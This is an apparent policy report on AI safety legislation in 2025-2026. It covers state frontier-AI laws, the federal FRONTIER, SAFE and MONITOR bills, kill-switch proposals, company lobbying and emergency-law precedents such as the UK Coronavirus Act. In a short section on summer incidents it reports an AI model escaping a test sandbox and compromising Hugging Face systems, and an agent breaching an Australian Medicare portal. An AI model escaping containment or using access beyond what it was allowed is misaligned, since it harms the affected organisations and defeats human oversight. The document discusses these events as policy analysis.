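New York's legislature had passed its own descendant of SB 1047, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, before Newsom signed SB 53. Like SB 53, it used a computing threshold and focused on catastrophic harm, but it was much stricter. It prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required incident reports within 72 hours, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

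New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill as a condition of signing it. Calvin told Politico that OpenAI pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to align RAISE with California's law, and the version she signed in late 2025 avoided large penalties and new liability. A group of political committees funded partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later spent well over $1 million against the congressional campaign of the act's lead sponsor.

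Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes it as modeled substantially on the other two. SB 315 uses California's thresholds of $500 million in revenue and more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. But it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

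The Illinois law also requires yearly independent audits, a requirement California had dropped twice. The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without a national standard. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties on safety plans and audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

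### "Reverse federalism" and the ceiling problem

Lehane calls this spread of similar laws "reverse federalism". A few large states adopt matching rules, developers follow them everywhere because they do business in those states, and Congress eventually writes the same rules into federal law. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. The attraction for Congress is that it would be adopting text that companies already have to follow and several legislatures have already debated.

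Lehane told Politico that he had modeled the plan on the technology industry's work on data privacy, where lobbyists won nearly identical laws in many states. Congress never passed a federal privacy law, so the precedent is not encouraging for the plan's last step. Privacy advocates saw the state laws as gifts to the industry, partly because people could not sue over violations.

The main objection to reverse federalism is that a weak first text may become the most that any government requires. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, describes OpenAI's plan as an effort to turn permissive laws in the largest states into a national framework. The first federal tobacco rule, in 1966, required a single line on cigarette packs saying that smoking "may be hazardous", and Bommasani and colleagues write that weak federal rules then preempted stronger state efforts. An AI law could do the same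 if Congress copied California's text and barred states from going further, a possibility that recurs in the federal bills of 2026.

OpenAI's statements have given critics some reason to worry. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, warned states in July against "policy creep" beyond a short list of shared elements. By September he wrote that matching laws did not have to stay fixed, and he endorsed four more bills that California's legislature had passed, including one to designate independent organisations to assess AI risks and one to regulate AI auditors. He said OpenAI had earlier declined to back some of them and had changed its mind because of a recent jump in capabilities.

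Illinois is the best evidence so far against the objection. Calvin had expected OpenAI to push for a copy of the California and New York laws, without audits, and was pleasantly surprised when it endorsed audits. But the audits only check whether a company has followed its own safety plan, whereas SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of a dangerous model. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the Illinois bill, pointed out to Dougherty that a company could follow its plan, pass the audit and still release such a model.

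## The federal frontier AI bills of 2026

At the start of 2026, the White House was trying to stop states from regulating AI. By early December, members of Congress had written three bills that would let the federal government block a dangerous model, none of which would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer, called two of the bills the strongest and most comprehensive AI bills to date. The drafts lawmakers published show how the text changed as public attention rose.

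### A large draft becomes a smaller bill

In March, the White House published its recommendations for a national AI law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report, groups them with an earlier action plan and executive order, through which the Trump administration tried to stay ahead of China by removing rules it thought burdensome.

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the announcement sharply changed how officials talked about AI. Those officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security and had worked mainly on preempting state safety laws. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity. Kingdon's focusing events involve visible harm, but here a demonstration of a model's capabilities was enough to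 make the White House act.

On June 4, days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft built on bipartisan bills from the House AI task force, which Obernolte had co-chaired and Trahan had served on. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists "large frontier developer", "critical safety incident" and "frontier AI framework" among the draft's defined terms, and California's SB 53 defines all three. The two sponsors also sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which has jurisdiction over most AI bills in the House. The cyber commission's members lacked that advantage on subjects outside defense.

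The draft went well beyond frontier safety. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it included a voluntary federal testing program, a study of content moderation and a duty to disclose AI-related mass layoffs. Its most disputed clause would have preempted, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models.

The draft was so broad that many groups objected to some part of it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor within ten days. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was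 still skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption clause was so sweeping that the bill would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed the clause.

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced only the part on frontier models, as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Four other members from both parties joined them. The bill's requirements would vary with developer size and include safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that seven weeks from discussion draft to introduced bill is fast for Congress on any subject.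 The sponsors had cut much of the material outside frontier safety but kept the preemption of state laws on frontier AI.

### The summer's incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing, and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to the policy podcast The Framework (2026). The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026).

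Lieu and Moran introduced their kill switch bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The incident cannot have prompted the core of FRONTIER, which its sponsors had already published in June. It may have prompted the kill switch bill, but the idea was already familiar from SB 1047, which had included a shutdown requirement two years earlier.

Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. According to Information Age, one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September.

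These incidents were weaker focusing events than the elixir deaths or thalidomide. The public heard about some of them months late, and Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. But the incidents met Kingdon's condition that an event confirm an existing worry. Safety researchers had long warned that AI systems might evade human control, and now members of Congress could cite real examples. When Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, presented a safety bill in November, she complained that companies wrote their own rules while their models broke out of test environments and hacked other firms.

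Company leaders also began asking for rules. On a Saturday in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry must slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and Elon Musk also supported the call. Three days earlier, in the essay that declared the policy window open, Lehane had called for mandatory national safety requirements and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He promised OpenAI would back serious proposals even if they were "not exactly what we would have designed". Calvin's account of OpenAI's lobbying in California is a reason to judge that promise by the bills the company later supports.

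That same month, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the most sweeping proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason, it would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

None of this led to a vote. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to schedule one on their bipartisan AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was preparing another kill switch bill. But senators in both parties expected nothing to pass (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*). Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" after listing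 what Congress had not yet finished, including the budget.

Rahm Emanuel, who had been President Obama's chief of staff, said he had never known an industry to ask for regulation like this. The industry's request removed one common reason for inaction, but Congress had little time. Members were weeks from an election, and any bill they did not finish would expire in January.

### Senator Warner's stock of small bills

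Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, explained the delay by saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." He had already prepared for such a moment by announcing "A Framework for America's AI Future" on July 21. It was a package of separate bills on data center accountability, safety testing before release, AI agents for consumers, and a fund for workers who have to change jobs. The Framework described itself as the most comprehensive Democratic AI platform of this Congress.

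The package is a small stockpile of policy proposals. Because the bills are separate, Warner can look for different co-sponsors on each subject. A worker fund could go into a spending bill, and the testing bill could go to a committee that handles technology. If a consumer's AI agent emptied thousands of bank accounts, Congress could take up the bill on agents without first settling an argument about data centers.

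The drawback of separate bills is that Congress can pass the easiest one and stop. A fund for workers would burden companies less than testing before release, and members who passed it could say that they had acted on AI. Kefauver lost the price provisions he cared about most even though they were in the same bill as the safety rules, and Congress could have dropped them more easily if they had been in a separate bill. Offices that write their bills separately may also define the same thing in different ways. Kennedy planned a shutdown bill although Lieu and Moran already had one, so someone would have to reconcile the texts before Congress could combine them.

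### What the companies proposed

Companies have been preparing text too. OpenAI published a *Blueprint for Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which called for common testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected in June that the blueprint "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence". The blueprint's most important requirements, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, depended on methods that did not yet exist. On the steps of readiness, it had reached the white paper stage before some of the technical work was done.

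Anthropic had gone further and written a bill, which it was circulating to lawmakers when Politico published a leaked copy on October 16. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER, mainly because of its clauses on audits, court orders and preemption.

The audit clause would have required outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. FRONTIER set standards for evaluators and required them to be licensed, while Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves. Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". This criticism seems right, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one.

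To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court with its own detailed case, beyond anything an evaluator had found. The judge would have decided every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and would have had to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not mention the harm to the public from leaving the model available.

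There is a case for involving a court, because officials could use a power to halt models against a company they disliked. Anthropic had already lost Pentagon work after a dispute with the government, and when CAIP proposed to let the president suspend AI work, critics called its bill authoritarian. But a judge can check for abuse without deciding each technical question from scratch. The blogger thezvi thought Anthropic worried more about rules the government might enforce against it than about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone.

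The preemption clause would have displaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, much as the July version of FRONTIER would have, but not child safety laws. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that courts would probably find it harder to restrict frontier models than under existing law.

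Critics worried most that the draft would preempt state laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as safe. Only another act of Congress could then strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, argued that a law preempting many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can change over time. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had recently said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027, which made a rigid law harder to defend.

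Hashim also considered the draft's rules on company security, models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research an improvement on FRONTIER. Within three days of the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the preemption language "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other objections.

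Hashim feared that a weak bill would use up the policy window and prevent a stronger one. That has not happened so far, since lawmakers published stronger text within two months. The leak probably helped, because critics could examine the draft before any member had agreed to sponsor it. If Anthropic had kept the text private until a crisis, Congress might have had only days to find the same problems.

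### The election and the three December bills

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. Because the question combined the two, some of these voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills, and the figure does not show how many wanted a frontier safety law.

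On November 19 Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Beyer said they were still asking experts and the relevant committees for comments on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By December 2 they had a full discussion draft, according to a release from Beyer's office carried by Targeted News Service. On December 3 Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, according to his release, also carried by Targeted News Service.

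Meanwhile, Trahan had revised FRONTIER. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, and a dash marks points where they describe only SAFE.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | SAFE | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
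| Power to block | Yes, but without binding federal safety standards | Yes, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Yes, since each advanced model needs approval before release |
| Liability | — | Developers pay for unintended actions their models take against third parties | — |
| Limits on automated AI research | None directly | CAISI may limit it | None directly |
| Preemption of stronger state laws | No | No | No |
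| Start dates | — | Emergency orders almost at once, most duties after 18 months | — |

The drug laws help explain how the proposals differ in the government's power to block a model. Under the 1938 act, a company could sell a new drug unless the government objected in time, and under the 1962 law it had to wait for approval. MONITOR follows the 1962 rule. SAFE is closer to the 1938 rule, although its evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally. Anthropic's draft put a heavier burden on the government than either drug law, because officials would have had to win in court before blocking a model.

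SAFE's testing plan would avoid auditors who depend on the companies for their income, but it would need many skilled government employees. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote in September that placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies was one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. His own bill nevertheless relies on outside organisations for the evaluations. These organisations could grow faster than a government agency but would need strict rules on independence.

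Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development. Under the bill, CAISI could require a company to state and obey limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it uses to develop them. Such a limit might cap the computing power that AI agents use to run research. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

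Sanders and Casar would write a ban into the statute, whereas SAFE would leave the decision to officials. Officials could adjust the limits as they learned more, but an administration that opposed limits could decline to set any. The idea of a ban has also spread beyond its first sponsors. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, Reason reported. That month, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, told the candidates for Senate majority leader to consider one.

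### One national rule, and open models

Preemption changed more than any other part of the bills. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. The July FRONTIER Act kept a version of that clause, but none of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. Jacobs described SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

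Supporters of a single national standard think a growing patchwork of state laws makes innovation harder, according to American Action Forum. Their best argument is that a developer trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule on training affects people in Texas who had no vote on it. The June draft tried to divide regulation on this basis, with federal rules for developing frontier models and state rules for most uses of them.

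State AI laws still differed little in 2026, at least for frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois had passed similar laws, and the largest companies could follow the strictest provisions everywhere. Compliance will become harder if states begin to disagree about what a safe model is. A three-year limit would have made preemption less risky for states, but Bullock still thought they would lose more from it than they would gain from the federal rules.

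Dropping preemption hurt the bill politically. Obernolte, the Republican who led the original FRONTIER Act, has not joined the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking. The preemption clause was one of the main reasons for members who wanted a single national rule to support the bill. It could easily return in 2027 in exchange for Republican votes or the president's signature.

Developers of open-weight models have a different objection. They cannot switch off other people's copies, so a broadly worded kill switch law could make it illegal to release such a model. Lehane, whose company keeps its strongest models closed, asked Congress not to let frontier safety rules become "open-weights policy by another name". He argued that most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier, that some customers need to run a model on their own computers, and that careless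 rules would protect the largest companies from competition.

A threshold based on capability would answer most of this objection by exempting weaker models. But Lehane also expects open models to approach today's frontier and become widely available. If today's best models are dangerous enough to need a shutdown mechanism, open models that later match them will be too, and nobody will be able to recall them. Hickenlooper leaves this conflict unresolved and wants the next Senate leader to examine how best to support open-source innovation.

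### How much time a ready bill saves

A law takes effect in three stages: someone drafts it, Congress passes it, and its duties begin. Preparing the text in advance shortens only the drafting stage.

Suppose Congress starts work on SAFE in the first week of January 2027, and that writing a comparable bill from scratch would take six months. The table below uses passage times from two earlier cases. The USA PATRIOT Act took 45 days from the September 11 attacks to the president's signature, and the cyber commission's provisions took almost ten months from the commission's report to the final vote on the defense bill.

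| | Drafting | Passage | Wait for most duties | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready text, passed in an emergency | None | 45 days | 18 months | August 2028 |
| Ready text, passed in a normal year | None | 10 months | 18 months | May 2029 |
| No text, passed in a normal year | 6 months | 10 months | 18 months | November 2029 |

In a normal year, having a draft ready saves six months out of 34. In the emergency case, the waiting period written into the bill makes up more than nine-tenths of the total time. Even in that case, most of SAFE's duties would begin seven months after Illinois's audit duties. If Clark is right about recursive self-improvement, they would also begin too late to govern its first appearance. In both normal-year cases, they would begin under the next president.

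A long wait may be needed because the new regulator would have to hire evaluators and someone would have to develop the tests that the Institute for Security and Technology found missing. CISA also got years to write its rules on reporting cyber incidents. If SAFE's standards had to be ready in two months, officials would probably copy whatever the companies already did.

But some duties need less time than others. SAFE gives the Commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. The largest developers already publish safety plans and report certain incidents to California, so Congress could require similar documents within weeks and allow longer for the safety standards. Congress could also pay CAISI to develop tests before any larger law passes. This would shorten the longest stage, which polishing the bill text cannot do.

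### Congress in January 2027

Trahan and Schiff will have to reintroduce their bills in January, and SAFE is still a discussion draft. SAFE is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, and Maloy is its only Republican sponsor.

Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to the Office of Sen. Hickenlooper (2026). Even if every Democrat supported a bill, it would still need at least four Republican votes to end a filibuster and eleven to override a veto. Some Republicans may be willing to support one. Moran has proposed two AI safety bills, and in December he argued in Transformer that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. In the same series, Trahan told Democrats not to wait for the 2028 election.

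President Trump's position is hard to predict. His administration began the year by fighting state safety laws, and in June it expressed doubts about strict federal requirements. But a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The president might accept a law that confirmed his powers, or he might prefer to use them without rules set by Congress.

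Executive action could help with the slowest part of the work if the December deadline gives auditors customers and experience before a federal law requires audits. But it is less secure than a statute, because the next president could drop it and a company could challenge it in court. Members of Congress who already find AI difficult may also take executive action as a reason to wait.

Senate Democrats also disagree about who should do the work. In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego of Arizona also asked for one in a letter his office published, with a list of subjects from children's safety to energy demand. On November 19, Hickenlooper put the idea to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the rivals for majority leader, and asked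 them for a "day-one plan" on AI regulation.

Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* that Van Hollen replied with three steps. He would move existing bipartisan bills through the Senate, create a joint committee with the House, and strengthen oversight by current committees. The bills he favours would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and hold developers liable for the risks they create.

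The Senate could set up a select committee by itself. A joint committee would need the House's agreement, but it could prevent the two chambers from writing incompatible bills, and it is close to the committee that Marsh recommended for investigating AGI. The established committees could use either one as an excuse for delay by waiting for its findings. Van Hollen's plan reduces that risk by moving bills at the same time. Hickenlooper wants his committee to complement the existing ones, which makes it less threatening to their chairs but leaves them able to ignore it.

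Members' knowledge of AI varies widely. Schiff wrote that he had spent four years learning about it from experts and companies, and that he was "not sure everyone in Congress has been doing the same". CeSIA's count of the members who had spoken publicly about AGI supports his doubt. A ready bill cannot make up for a lack of knowledge, because members and staff who do not understand a licensing rule will struggle to defend it when companies ask for exemptions.

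When Congress tried to educate itself about AI in 2023, Schumer, then majority leader, held much of the Senate's work in private. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, who run the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected at the time and now want the next leader to hold public hearings. Public testimony would also help with drafting, because it would leave a record for the staff who have to revise these bills in January, many of whom did not attend the 2023 sessions.

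## Laws and agreements written in advance for an emergency

An AI emergency could arrive before Congress passes any of its current draft bills. Governments sometimes prepare for emergencies by drafting a law and keeping it ready. British officials did this after a pandemic exercise in 2016, and Parliament used much of their work in the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. The draft saved time, but officials had written it for influenza, and the lockdown in England rested on a law from 1984. For AI, researchers have published a draft treaty and a method for working out what governments would need to do in a crisis. American law still gives the government no power meant for halting a dangerous model.

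### The flu bill behind the Coronavirus Act

Exercise Cygnus tested Britain's response to a severe flu pandemic. Over three days in October 2016, more than 950 people worked through the seventh week of an imaginary outbreak. They came from 13 government departments, the health service, several prisons and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In the scenario, the virus could affect half the population at its peak, and 200,000 to 400,000 more people than usual could die if the government did nothing. The UK government's *UK pandemic preparedness* (2020) lists the need for "legislative easements" among the exercise's four main lessons. An easement temporarily relaxes a legal requirement, such as the registration rules that keep a retired nurse from going back to work.

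Officials then drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill with other departments and the devolved governments. By 2020, departments had considered which legal powers they would need in a pandemic.

The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic on March 11, 2020. Six days later, the UK Department of Health and Social Care's *Coronavirus bill* (2020) set out what a new law would contain. The government introduced the bill on March 19, and it became law on March 25. The Institute for Government's *Coronavirus Act 2020* reports that the bill passed through Parliament in just four sitting days.

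The government credits the flu draft for this speed. It is probably right, because officials could hardly have settled so many subjects from nothing in a week. The UK government's *Coronavirus Bill Explanatory Notes* (2020) list inquests, pensions, food supply, sick pay, schools, video hearings in court and the postponement of elections, among others. The British system also helped, because Boris Johnson's government had a large majority in the House of Commons and controlled its timetable. Congress would probably have taken longer with the same draft.

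Two clauses from the flu bill let retired health workers return quickly and protected health workers against negligence claims. They suited COVID-19 as well as flu, because any serious pandemic leaves hospitals short of staff. Other parts of the flu plan suited COVID-19 less well. The UK government still expected the National Pandemic Influenza Service to relieve hospitals, according to *Coronavirus bill*, its summary of the bill's expected effects. Under the flu strategy, that service let patients get antiviral drugs without seeing a doctor, but in March 2020 doctors had no such drug for COVID-19.

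Some easements also meant that people who needed help could receive less of it. The Health Foundation's *Coronavirus Act 2020* describes one that let local authorities give priority to people with the most urgent care needs.

### Why the lockdown rested on an older law

On March 23, Johnson told people to stay at home. The regulations enforcing this in England took effect on March 26, the day after the Coronavirus Act became law. But ministers made them under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 rather than the new Act, as Sinclair noted in an article for the Legal Action Group.

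They could do so because Parliament had amended the 1984 Act in 2008 to let ministers in England and Wales make regulations against the spread of any infection. In an urgent case, ministers could bring the regulations into force before Parliament voted on them. Scotland and Northern Ireland had no equivalent, so the new Act gave their governments powers to make lockdown rules, as the Institute for Government explains. The new Act also contained powers over gatherings and premises in England, but the 1984 Act made them largely unnecessary.

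Cygnus had done little to prepare officials for a lockdown. Its planners set it in the treatment and escalation phases of a pandemic and did not design it to find ways of preventing widespread transmission. A general power over infections therefore proved more useful for the lockdown, the biggest decision of the crisis, than a bill officials had drafted for a pandemic. This supports the case for broad emergency powers that Alvarez and colleagues made after the 2008 bank rescue.

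But broad powers let ministers write rules in a hurry, and these can be unclear. Sinclair noted that officials told people to exercise outdoors only once a day, although the regulations did not expressly set that limit.

The new Act raised similar worries. The law firm HSF Kramer (2020) warned that the Act gave ministers "Henry VIII powers", which let them amend acts of Parliament by regulation, and that Parliament was unlikely to examine such changes properly during a crisis. Members of several parties proposed that the Act expire after six months instead of two years. Parliament kept the two-year limit for some provisions but had to review others every six months, and the health secretary had to report every few months on which powers the government had used.

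### Preparing for the wrong disease

The public inquiry into the pandemic was far harsher than the government's own account. Its chair, Hallett (2024), concluded in *Module 1 report* that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic." The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with flu, and officials virtually abandoned it when they first faced COVID-19. Britain also had no system for testing, contact tracing and isolation that it could expand quickly. In 2019, many people at home and abroad had thought Britain was one of the best-prepared countries in the world.

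Hallett also found that the government had not learned enough from earlier exercises, but the government said it had accepted and acted on all 22 recommendations from Cygnus. Both can be true, because officials could carry out every recommendation from a flu exercise and still be unready for a disease that called for a different response.

She still recommended planning, with one strategy for all large emergencies, a wide range of scenarios for each type and a full reassessment at least every three years. The inquiry's second report, excerpted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), puts planning for multiple scenarios first among its lessons but accepts that no plan can cover everything. The UK government replied that it had already changed its crisis structures and published a new resilience plan.

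Hallett also wanted more "hibernated" research, meaning studies that scientists design in advance and keep up to date until an outbreak begins. These studies are the scientific equivalent of a ready bill. From 2009 to January 2020 the British government committed about £3.8 million to nine such contracts, or roughly £380,000 a year, from a research body that spends more than £1 billion. CAIP, the advocacy group that closed in 2025, also struggled to find money to keep its proposals ready between crises.

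### Chatham House's case for "off-the-shelf" agreements

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues also use COVID-19 as a cautionary example in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 paper from Chatham House, a London think tank. They argue that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible at present, mainly because the United States and China each put national advantage first. A serious crisis might briefly change that, and they want governments to have agreements ready by then. They call this approach "explicitly second-best".

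Under their plan, diplomats would settle the core of a treaty in advance, including its scope, main obligations and wording, and how countries would check compliance. The rest would be written in modules, so that negotiators could choose the parts that fit the crisis. Governments could help write the text without yet agreeing to obey it, which makes early talks easier. Wilkinson and colleagues cite as a precedent the 2016 Kigali Amendment, an agreement to phase down a group of refrigerant gases. An American-led draft had been ready for years before enough countries supported it. Kigali shows that a draft can still be useful years after it is written, but it is weak evidence about emergencies, because no sudden disaster produced the agreement.

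The treaties would include "red lines", levels or types of AI risk that governments agree beforehand to treat as unacceptable. If someone crossed one, for example by using AI to design a biological weapon, governments would start a response they had already agreed on, such as reporting the threat to each other. Within each country, emergency powers would take effect automatically when preset conditions were met. Officials could then demand data from companies and temporarily restrict an AI system's operation, subject to court oversight and public reporting.

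Much of the evidence for this plan comes from the WannaCry attack of May 2017, in which malicious software locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. The attack cost Britain's health service £92 million. Some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because they had not received central advice early enough. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the National Cyber Security Centre, a new government body with the expertise to coordinate the response, as well as informal contacts between experts. Britain later centralised its handling of cyber crises. Few international rules followed, which the paper attributes to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

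WannaCry was an unusually easy crisis, though. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, and an independent researcher stopped the spread on the evening of the attack by buying a web domain. The paper says the attack helped to clarify the UN's norms for how states should behave online, which had existed since 2015.

COVID-19 was a far larger crisis but produced much less agreement. The World Health Organization could not enforce its advice, governments competed for vaccines, and countries argued about where the virus came from. The Pandemic Agreement that countries later adopted leaves important commitments vague or voluntary. Wilkinson and colleagues infer that a crisis is more likely to lead to lasting rules if its cause is clear, it harms the major powers equally, people trust the experts involved, and a suitable institution already exists.

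The AI incidents of 2026, including the breaches at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal, met few of these conditions. When a company from one country harms another country, the victim has someone to blame, and the United States and China have no shared loss to bring them together. If AI trading systems caused a financial crash in New York and Shanghai on the same day, that would be a better basis for a treaty. Nobody can choose which crisis comes first, so drafting a treaty in modules would be more useful than drafting a single finished text.

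### A draft treaty on superintelligence

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development, borrowing from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have written a full agreement, with 15 articles and detailed notes, called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a nonprofit that studies the danger from superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe.

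Member countries would promise not to pursue superintelligence or allow anyone under their control to pursue it. The United States and China would form the first Executive Council and would have to agree on every major decision. A technical body under the council would track chips and check training runs. The main limits depend on how many operations a developer uses to train a model.

| Training run | Rule |
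|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| Over 10^24 operations | Banned, unless the technical body allows an exception |
| Over 10^23 operations of further training on a model older than the agreement | Banned |

The ban starts at a hundredth of the computing power at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so it would have been illegal. The technical body could still order a pause in a training run that inspectors had approved if the model began to show worrying abilities. The body's director could change the limits immediately in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

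To enforce these limits, inspectors would need to know where the chips were, so each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 useful training operations a second. An undeclared cluster of that size could reach the lower limit of 10^22 operations in a week, but would need two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24.

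Better training methods would weaken this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that once needed 10^24 operations would need little more than 10^22 after four years. They would therefore also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. A ready treaty would also go out of date quickly. By the same estimate, a year after they published the draft, its main limit would have to fall to about 3 × 10^23 operations to exclude the same abilities.

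Countries could also ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft lets both countries keep using satellites and spies, which only partly makes up for the veto.

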